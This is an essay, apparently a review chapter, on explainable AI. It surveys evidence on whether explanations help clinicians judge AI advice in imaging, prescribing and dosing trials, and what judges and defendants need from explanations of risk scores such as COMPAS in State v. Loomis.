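*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos et al., 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explainable AI to cancer scans. Although medical researchers know who will use the explanation and what for, 82% of the studies used only post-hoc methods, and 6% used only interpretable models.

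About half of the studies, 193, reported some check on the explanations. In 104 of these, the researchers relied mainly on the opinions of doctors or other users, typically about whether the explanations seemed reasonable. Only 10 relied on quantitative measures, and most of those measures assessed the model's predictions rather than its explanations.

Doctors' opinions of an explanation show how plausible it seems to them, and a faithful explanation can seem implausible. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a model that uses a real pattern in the data that experts don't yet know about. An expert might reject an accurate explanation of that model because it looks wrong.

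Most of this work is also hard to repeat or build on. Only 65 of the 371 studies (17.5%) shared their code. Forty-five (12.1%) reported building the model into decision support, and few of those systems reached clinical use. Fotopoulos and colleagues add that researchers rarely improved their models using what they learned from checking the explanations.

There are some signs of progress. The share of studies reporting integration into decision support rose from 6% in 2017–2023 to 17% in 2024. Researchers have kept producing methods, but recent studies are also more likely to state a specific aim, such as making the output consistent with the standard system radiologists use to describe breast lesions. The review covered only English-language studies in two databases and may have missed work in computer science journals.

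Studies that test explanations with clinicians are usually small. Gambetti and colleagues found 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support in leading journals and conferences, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians each. *Evaluating explanation performance for clinical decision support systems for non-imaging data* (Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar, 2025) found that researchers commonly combined technical measures with ratings of trust and usability, but paid little attention to involving patients.

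### Do definitions have to come first?

In the survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said an explanation method had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one said it hadn't helped at all. That is a reason to keep developing quick, practical methods while the theory is unfinished.

The weight these answers deserve depends on what the respondents used explanations for. A developer who uses an explanation to find a fault can check it by fixing the fault and seeing whether the model improves. Someone who uses an explanation to increase trust has no such check, because an unfaithful explanation can also increase trust. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that some practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

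It may also be too early to lay foundations. If many current methods turn out to be worthless, proving theorems about them would waste time. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that the foundations they mean are agreed goals and ways of testing, which future methods could also use.

The computer scientist David Bau defended curiosity-driven research in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). As Orgad and colleagues summarise his argument, nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. This only partly conflicts with the position of Moshkovitz and colleagues, who don't want researchers to stop developing methods. They mainly criticise methods presented as helping users, and they exempt research on a model's internals that aims at scientific understanding.

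The most serious challenge is that explanation research might develop as deep learning did. Engineers built neural networks that worked well before anyone had a theory of why, and the theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues think explanation research is unlikely to develop this way, because shared benchmarks showed when neural networks were improving. Explanation research has no such measure of progress, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion.

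This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with deep learning, but it doesn't show that definitions must come first. Researchers could rank image classifiers without agreeing on what it means to see, because they had pictures with known labels. Explanation research may likewise need tests with known answers more than a general definition of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues also seem to see a need for such tests, since one of their open problems is what the field's equivalent of ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, would be.

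Some tests of this kind already exist. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, recommends measuring progress on tasks such as finding a hidden goal in a model built for the test, or predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes brain scans to which researchers added artificial lesions, so that they knew what an explanation should highlight. AxBench also gave a clear result, which was unfavourable to sparse autoencoders.

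But such tests are useful only if the task resembles the real one. Highlighting an artificial lesion shows that a method can locate a known change in an image, but not that a radiologist who sees the highlighted area will make fewer mistakes. Moshkovitz and colleagues seem right on the narrower point that researchers must say what an explanation is for before choosing a test.

Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues instead that a correct answer exists and that researchers disagree because they have hardly tried to find it. He thinks the answer is a causal model, which describes what causes what in the system we are asking about. He proves that anyone with the true causal model could correctly answer the main questions people ask about data, models and decisions. However, he defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, so much of his conclusion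 follows from that definition.

His argument still helps separate questions about the model from questions about the patient. We can answer the former by changing an input and running the model again, but questions about the patient depend on what causes what in her body, which we may not be able to learn from hospital records alone.

A test with a known answer could also involve doctors. Researchers could train a sepsis model to rely on something irrelevant, such as which ward ordered the blood test. They could then show doctors its alerts with and without explanations, and count how many noticed the fault. Researchers could do this without a general definition of explanation, but they would have to decide that the explanation's purpose is to help doctors catch faults. An explanation meant to speed up treatment would need a different test.

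## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving two groups of clinicians the same AI advice, explaining it to only one group, and counting the correct decisions in each. Many studies instead compare explained advice with no advice, so any improvement may come entirely from the advice.

The count should also separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong, because clinicians can follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice (under-reliance). An explanation that only makes the software more persuasive will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, and these effects can cancel out in a single accuracy figure.

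Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, doctors follow 85% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They accept 68 right answers and reject 12 wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 80 cases. If persuasive explanations raise the follow rates to 95% and 70%, doctors decide correctly in 82 cases (76 + 6), but they catch only 6 of the tool's 20 errors instead of 12. At a hospital where the tool is right in only 60 of 100 cases, the same increases would reduce correct decisions from 75 to 69.

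### Right advice and wrong advice

A randomised trial in 13 American states, run between April 2022 and January 2023, made both separations. In it, 457 hospital clinicians used patients' symptoms, examinations, laboratory results and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. On two cases without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the X-ray.

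The ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations therefore recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the loss.

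Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The researchers wrote the recommendations and made a third of them wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient whose heart disease made it a poor choice. Five experts had scored each drug from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without advice.

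Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation, or with prescribing rules compiled by experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Some came with a placebo explanation, which was only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
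|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the advice was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When it was wrong, clinicians did worst with the four facts, scoring 0.262, the only score significantly below the 0.357 they had scored alone. Clinicians who saw the same wrong advice without an explanation also scored lower than they had alone, at 0.298. The difference between 0.298 and 0.262 could be due to chance, so these results don't prove that the facts made wrong advice more harmful.

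### Adding a heat map to a prediction

Most studies with medical images have tested heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. Only the first increase was significant. When the map led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

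More detailed explanations can make clinicians' decisions worse. In another study from the review, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. They made less accurate diagnoses with the detailed versions than with the simplest AI output, and found them harder to understand.

Very few studies have taken place during real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency doctors received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays of patients with possible COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. The predictions had no effect either, so the study can't isolate the effect of the maps. Another study in real clinical settings reported significantly better diagnoses across three centres.

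Of the 34 studies in the review that explicitly measured clinical decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but some of these studies compared explained advice with no AI at all. Ud Din and colleagues also count the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an improvement, although most of it came from the prediction rather than the explanation.

Most of the studies are also small. Two thirds involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes, for example by including cases that the model had misclassified. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. The review found that almost no studies measured what happened to patients, and none followed clinicians over time to see whether they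 learned when to trust the software.

### Two trials that found a gain

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, built a model that explains its diagnosis in dermatologists' terms, naming the features of a mole that suggest melanoma and showing where they are. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with AI advice alone and then with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

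The gain was statistically significant but amounted to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the images with plain advice first, so some of the gain could have come from seeing them a second time.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain in a randomized trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to type a diagnosis for each of 20 cases, based on a short description and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 as a short answer with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or as a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

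Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. The advantage over the short answer was no longer significant at the usual level after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills.

Part of the gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought changed some of its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right, up from 15 with short answers. Radiologists followed roughly nine in ten correct diagnoses, so one more correct diagnosis could by itself raise their accuracy by up to about 4.5 points.

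To check this, the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every version or wrong in every version. The chain of thought then had no significant effect, but they point out that this also removed the cases where the advice made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, the chain of thought still did better. The trial gives some evidence that explanations help, but it doesn't establish that the written reasoning itself added 7 points.

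Spitzer and colleagues think the chain of thought helped radiologists notice the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list, but not with the short answer. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis 80% of the time with the list, 31% with the short answer and 30% with the chain of thought.

The radiologists may not have checked the steps closely, either. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 94% of the time if the chain of thought contained an error and 91% of the time if it did not. If they had been checking closely, the errors should have made them doubt the diagnosis. These percentages come from a handful of cases, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that faulty reasoning made radiologists less likely to agree.

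### When clinicians reject good advice

In several trials, clinicians made too little use of the AI's advice, although researchers who worry about over-reliance often hope that explanations will make clinicians more sceptical. Clinicians in the antidepressant trial would have scored 0.667 by always accepting the recommendation, but averaged only 0.356 when they were shown it. They had no chance to learn how far to trust the software, because Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model.

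In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings made a decision first and then saw the AI's advice. Average accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Failing to use the advice was a more common and more serious problem than accepting it too readily.

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), they also failed to account for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and the AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

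Explanations might help by making good advice more convincing. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* that suggests this. Fifty radiologists and 75 less expert readers, including medical trainees, looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They read the scans without AI, with only an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time.

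When the AI was right and the scan had annotations, the odds of a correct reading were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who would be right 80% of the time alone would then be right 88% of the time. Because the comparison is with unaided reading, it doesn't show how much the annotations helped beyond the AI's prediction alone. It also leaves out cases where the AI was wrong.

An earlier report, apparently of the same trial, comes closer to answering this. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) found that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Overall, readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice.

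That result partly reflects how often the AI was right. With 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the right predictions and accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes four mistakes by rejecting advice and three by accepting it. If only half of the 50 predictions were right, the same reader would average 2.5 mistakes from rejecting advice and 7.5 from accepting it. Most of the sepsis alerts in Wong and colleagues' study were false, so a hospital using that system can't assume that under-reliance is the bigger problem.

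An explanation that reduces under-reliance may also increase over-reliance. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* cites earlier research finding that explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe a small study in which explanations raised clinicians' confidence in both right and wrong predictions. They also cite a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps, with or without accompanying numbers, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. To reduce both under-reliance and over-reliance, an explanation has to be more convincing when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

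### Trust and satisfaction are not accuracy

Clinicians usually say they like explanations. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and 20 of 22 studies found that clinicians considered the explanations useful for their work. This may be why explanations have a better reputation than the accuracy results justify.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) studied dermatologists' accuracy, confidence and trust when using an earlier version of the melanoma system. Their main finding was that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and trust in the system, compared with plain AI advice. They did not report a similar gain in accuracy among their main findings. Greater confidence is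 useful when a dermatologist's diagnosis is right, but it may make a dermatologist who is wrong less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Clinicians' ratings of advice also don't always reflect how accurate their decisions are or how often they follow it. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, although those who saw the chain of thought were the most accurate. In the antidepressant trial, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful but followed them less. Those who said they were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

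Clinicians may not know whether they have understood an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues report a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often rated their understanding higher than it was. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

A trial of insulin dosing shows that confidence does not always match accuracy. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose doses for 40 patient records and compared their choices with those of an expert panel.

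| Help | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI's recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explained advice was significantly better than no help, but not significantly better than the recommended dose alone. The trial had only eight clinicians, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

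The researchers had also adjusted the explanations to agree with medical knowledge. Their method resembles SHAP but includes interactions between inputs. At first it sometimes gave explanations that doctors considered wrong, such as one in which a rise in blood sugar counted towards a lower dose. The team added constraints to discourage such results, but these changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. If the model did respond to blood sugar in the wrong direction, the constraints could produce a sensible explanation that hid a dangerous fault.

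He and colleagues then tested deliberately bad explanations on ten cases. They kept the AI's recommended doses but shuffled the reasons so that they no longer made medical sense, without telling the clinicians. On a score that combined accuracy and confidence, clinicians benefited less from the AI's help or did worse with it, especially junior clinicians. So the content of an explanation can affect decisions, and a bad one can undermine advice that would otherwise have helped.

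### Why the results differ

Ud Din and colleagues found more consistent benefits from example-based and concept-based explanations than from heat maps. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians made better decisions when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives makes clinicians think, whereas they can look at a heat map passively.

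This evidence is still limited. The largest study of example-based explanations compared counterfactual images with LIME and another attribution method in 118 non-experts, who preferred the counterfactuals and understood them better. The best evidence for concept-based explanations comes from prostate MRI. Radiologists rated attribution maps poorly in one study and did not find lesions more accurately with them in another, but a third study reported better scoring with interactive concepts. These three studies had only seven to ten radiologists each and used different designs, so something other than the explanations could account for the difference in results.

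According to the 2024 melanoma study, a heat map can also mislead because it doesn't show which feature in the highlighted area the model responded to. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the AI relied on it, when the AI may have responded to a surgical pen mark in the same area. That could make a wrong prediction more convincing.

Expertise also affects the results, but not always in the same way. In the insulin trial, only the less experienced clinicians improved significantly with explained advice. In the brain scan trial, novices were especially likely to find annotations more useful than plain predictions. Novices have more to learn from an explanation but are less able to see when it is wrong, which fits the harm that shuffled reasons did to junior clinicians. But in the study that showed similar past cases, specialists benefited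 most. Even without considering explanations, Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes a study in which AI assistance improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others', so an average can hide clinicians who would do better without the tool.

Explanations take time to read. In the brain scan trial, correct annotated advice saved an average of 1.8 seconds per scan compared with no AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chains of thought in Spitzer and colleagues' trial averaged 189 words, three times the length of the short answers. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and text length, the chains of thought's advantage over the short answers fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. Length alone can't explain the gain, since the lists were slightly longer than the chains of thought and helped less. But radiologists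 in the trial had no time limit, and a doctor with a full emergency department might not read 189 words about each patient.

The timing of the advice may also matter. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. This may partly explain the small gain in *Calibrating Reliance*, where the professionals had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Showing the advice earlier might increase its influence, even when it is wrong.

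### Can the clinician check the answer?

Perhaps the most useful way to distinguish explanations is by whether they let the clinician verify the advice. If the AI marks a spot on a brain scan as bleeding, a radiologist can look at the spot and judge for herself, however the model found it. Similarly, if the AI explains a melanoma diagnosis by pointing to an irregular network of pigment, a dermatologist can look for that network in the image.

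A chain of thought can work the same way, even if it isn't faithful, because a radiologist can check its claims against the scan and her own knowledge. The list of five diagnoses gave brief reasons but no connected argument that radiologists could test. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list may also have discouraged them from considering other diagnoses.

The four facts in the antidepressant trial were much less useful for checking the advice. A clinician could confirm all four against the patient's history and still not know whether the recommended drug was a good choice. A list of facts that support a drug may also distract her from a heart condition that should rule it out. Similarly, a heat map over a cloudy area of lung doesn't help the doctor decide whether the cloudiness is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure.

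This account fits many of the results, but none of these trials tested it directly by giving clinicians the same advice with explanations that were easier or harder to check. It also fits some results badly. Clinicians could have compared the prescribing rules with the patient's history, but the rules made no significant difference to their choices. Radiologists who could check GPT-4's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw only a short answer. An explanation that can be checked helps clinicians catch errors only if they check it and know enough to recognise a mistake.

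Checking also works better for some errors than for others. If the AI marks bleeding where there is none, the radiologist can look at the mark and reject it. If the AI misses a bleed and reports a normal scan, there is no mark to check, so she has to search the whole scan herself to catch the error, as she would without the software.

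## What do judges and defendants need from an explanation?

A judge who doubts a risk score can't check it the way a radiologist can check an AI's advice by looking at the scan again, because the score predicts something that hasn't happened yet.

She may also never find out whether the score was right. Laboratory tests often confirm or rule out an infection within days, but if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. If she releases him, what he does still doesn't show whether the score was right. Suppose a court releases anyone whose risk of a new arrest is below 40%, and it releases 100 people whose risk really is 30%. Police will arrest about 30 of them again, even though the court applied its rule correctly every time.

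The result of a single case proves little, so courts depend on procedure. The judge gives reasons, the parties can challenge the evidence, and a higher court can review the decision. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) trace the first two safeguards to the right to a fair trial in Europe. They found no case law on what that right requires when a judge uses AI.

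A judge needs to understand a score well enough to explain how much weight she gave it. A defendant needs information he can use to show that the score is wrong, and an explanation that satisfies the judge may not provide it.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known court case on this problem began in Wisconsin in 2013, when prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited them among the reasons for refusing probation.

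Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its method of weighing the inputs as a trade secret, so he could not assess whether his score was accurate. He also objected that the score described groups of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers listed in his COMPAS report, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the decision. A judge may consider a score, it held, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also required future pre-sentence reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

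- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it calculates the scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin;
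- its developers designed it for decisions that the corrections department makes after sentencing.

These warnings are the same for every defendant. They give a judge reason to discount the score but no way to tell by how much, and they don't help anyone find out whether a particular score is wrong. The right to check the answers helps more, but Loomis had no way to learn whether correcting an answer would have changed his score.

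The judges of the Wisconsin Supreme Court had trouble understanding COMPAS. *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks, 2019) quotes a separate opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result but wrote that "this court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". At the hearing, the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Abrahamson wanted sentencing judges to put on record how they had considered such a tool, including its strengths and limitations.

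Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, but it declined. The federal government had opposed his request, but accepted in its brief that some uses of a secret algorithm might violate due process. One of its examples was denying a defendant access to the facts about his criminal and personal history that went into the score.

### Should courts work out the rules?

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that judges should demand explanations of such tools and develop the requirements for those explanations case by case. Judges have their own reasons to do so, since the law requires many of them to justify their sentences, and a judge who relies on a tool she doesn't understand risks reversal on appeal. Courts that use unreliable tools also damage their own standing.

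Deeks thinks that case-by-case rulings would suit this subject because different people need different explanations. A court that reviews a government agency's new regulation may want to know how the agency's model performs overall. In a sentencing case, the judge may want that too, while the defendant needs an account of his own score. Both might also want to rerun the tool to see whether the score would change if the defendant were ten years older or had one fewer arrest. She would have courts judge an explanation by how well it exposes errors and bias, and by whether its audience can understand it.

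She also has two answers to companies that claim trade secrecy. A court can order the parties to keep what they learn confidential, or someone can build a second model that imitates the first and explain that one instead. The second option is risky because an imitation can match most of the original's predictions and still yield a false explanation of them, as Rudin's example of a rearrest model showed.

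Deeks admits that court-made rules would be less predictable than a statute, at least at first. They also depend on somebody bringing a good case. Loomis asked for more than the courts gave him, and the result was a set of warnings. Deeks wonders why courts had not begun to insist on explanations by 2019. She suggests that the technology was new, trade secrecy was an obstacle, and judges may have lacked the confidence to use explanations.

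### What judges do with risk scores

Deeks hopes that explanations will also make judges more willing to question a score. That assumes judges accept scores too readily, but the randomised trial in Dane County by Kosuke Imai and colleagues gives little sign that they do. The judge's decisions matched the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations in only about five more cases per hundred when the judge saw the assessment. The team's first analysis found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, and a later one by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that decisions about cash bail became no more accurate.

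This trial compared hearings with and without the assessment, so it can't show what an explanation adds. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment that compared AI advice with and without explanations concerning fairness. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of decisions without the explanations and 56.6% with them. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305), and with 48 participants the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants' confidence in their decisions did not change significantly either.

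Irish Legal News' *New research explores judicial attitudes to AI* describes focus groups with 12 senior British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court. Some of the judges' comments were sceptical. Neither these discussions nor the Dane County trial tested an explanation on sitting judges. To do that, researchers could give judges the same scores with and without explanations, plant errors in some of the records, and count how many the judges notice.

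Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on criminal risk assessment from computer science, economics, law, criminology and psychology, and found that differing concepts and assumptions make it difficult to tell what is known. Researchers have paid even less attention to the people these decisions affect. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of what happened to individuals in the British justice system after AI helped to sort, advise on or decide their cases.

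### Accepting a ruling and being able to challenge it

In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced that explanations make people more willing to accept an unfavourable ruling. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation.

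| Explanation | Intention to appeal (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

Both explanations also raised trust. Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

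Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss theories on which a fair procedure matters not only because it corrects errors but also for its own sake, because it treats people as having a say in what happens to them. A losing party who understands the process may have less reason to feel disregarded by a machine.

But it doesn't show that the explanations were adequate. An account of how the AI works in general contains nothing about the participant's own case, yet it reduced the intention to appeal nearly as much as an account of the recommendation. A false explanation might have reassured people just as well. Neither the participants nor the researchers could tell whether the imagined ruling was correct. If it was wrong, a participant who decided not to appeal gave up the chance to have it corrected.

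A better test would give some participants a ruling with an error they could find, such as someone else's conviction listed as theirs. A good explanation should make those participants more likely to appeal and the others less likely.

Another experiment, which did not involve courts, suggests that acceptance can rise for the wrong reasons. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants learned that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information that they had. They still agreed with it more often when they saw its reasoning, in about 81% of decisions compared with 77% when they didn't. Brief and extensive reasoning had nearly the same effect. A judge who has information about a defendant that the software lacks could be in the same position.

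### Contestability and recourse

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that much research on explanation has helped people with recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, rather than with contesting the decision they received. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct. For example, a bank tells a rejected applicant to pay off her other debts, and by doing so she becomes someone who will repay a loan. Contestability starts from the possibility that the bank was wrong about her when it rejected her.

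For a prisoner seeking parole, recourse might mean finishing a treatment programme before the next hearing. Advising him to do that is useful if his score was right. But if the score was high because a clerk entered someone else's conviction, he shouldn't have to finish a programme to make up for the clerk's mistake.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish this from justifying a model as a whole, which is a matter for experts. Developers and authorities have to show that a model is reliable, but the person affected has to find the error in his own case. A tool can therefore pass every validation study without giving him the information he needs to challenge a mistake.

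Freiesleben and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing the decision someone received with the decision that the facts support. For a court that detains people above a certain risk, the comparison is

actual decision: detain if p̂(x̃) > τ

supported decision: detain if p(x) > τ

Here x stands for the true values of the facts the model uses, and x̃ for the values in the file. p is the true probability of a new arrest given x, p̂ is the model's estimate of that probability, and τ is the highest risk the court will accept. If the two decisions differ, the defendant has grounds to overturn the one he received. He doesn't need to dispute the court's values, because his argument relies on the court's own threshold.

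A defendant has stronger grounds to challenge a decision if it is wrong about what he would do, regardless of the model's inputs. He can rarely prove the error directly, for the same reason that a judge rarely learns whether her decision was right.

### Errors somewhere nearby

An explanation can reveal that a model behaves strangely. In a test on German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found a rejected applicant whom their model would have accepted if she had asked for slightly more money, 1,382 instead of 1,344. This looks like a mistake, since a bigger loan is normally harder to repay. But the explanation doesn't show which of the two decisions was wrong, and perhaps the model should have rejected both requests.

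They prove the general point with a small invented model, which we can restate for a court. Let x measure the length of a defendant's criminal record from 0 to 1, and suppose the true risk of a new arrest is equal to x. The court detains people whose risk is above 50%. Its model gets the risk badly wrong:

- up to x = 0.5, it estimates the risk as 2x;
- above 0.5, it estimates the risk as 2 − 2x, so a longer record lowers the estimate.

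Suppose the model puts the risk of a man with x = 0.7 at 60%, and the court detains him. According to a counterfactual explanation, he would have gone free with a record of 0.76, because the model would then have estimated his risk at 48%. He can reasonably object that someone with a slightly worse record should not get a better result. He has found a real error, but the error is releasing the person with the worse record, whose true risk is 76%. His own true risk is 70%, so the court was right to detain him.

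LIME gives him a similar argument. It shows that the estimated risk falls as the record gets longer, which contradicts common sense and proves that some of the estimates are wrong. But the slope may not even prove that the model makes a wrong decision nearby. LIME would show the same slope for a man at x = 0.6, yet the model makes the right decision for everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

An anchor for the first man would be the rule that the model detains anyone with a record between 0.25 and 0.75. The rule shows that the model wrongly detains people with records between 0.25 and 0.5, whose true risk is no more than 50%, but he isn't in that group.

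In this example, all three explanations are faithful to the model, and his expectations about criminal records are correct. In practice, the explanations or his expectations could be wrong, which would weaken his case further. Freiesleben and colleagues add that most models make errors somewhere, so someone who finds one learns little about the particular decision.

That seems right if the defendant has to prove that the decision was wrong. It is less convincing when the score is only advice. A lawyer can discredit a witness without proving that the testimony was false, and might similarly persuade a judge to ignore a tool that gives better scores to defendants with longer criminal records. The judge would then have to decide on the other evidence, which might or might not favour the defendant.

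### A wrong entry in the record

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend looking for three other kinds of evidence to overturn a decision. The simplest is an error in the facts on file.

The 21-year-old man discussed earlier had a PSA score of 5 for a new arrest, partly because of a pending charge. Suppose that the county recommends cash bail for anyone who scores 5 or more, and that the charge belongs to another man with the same name. Without that charge, the 21-year-old's score falls to 3, below the county's threshold for recommending cash bail.

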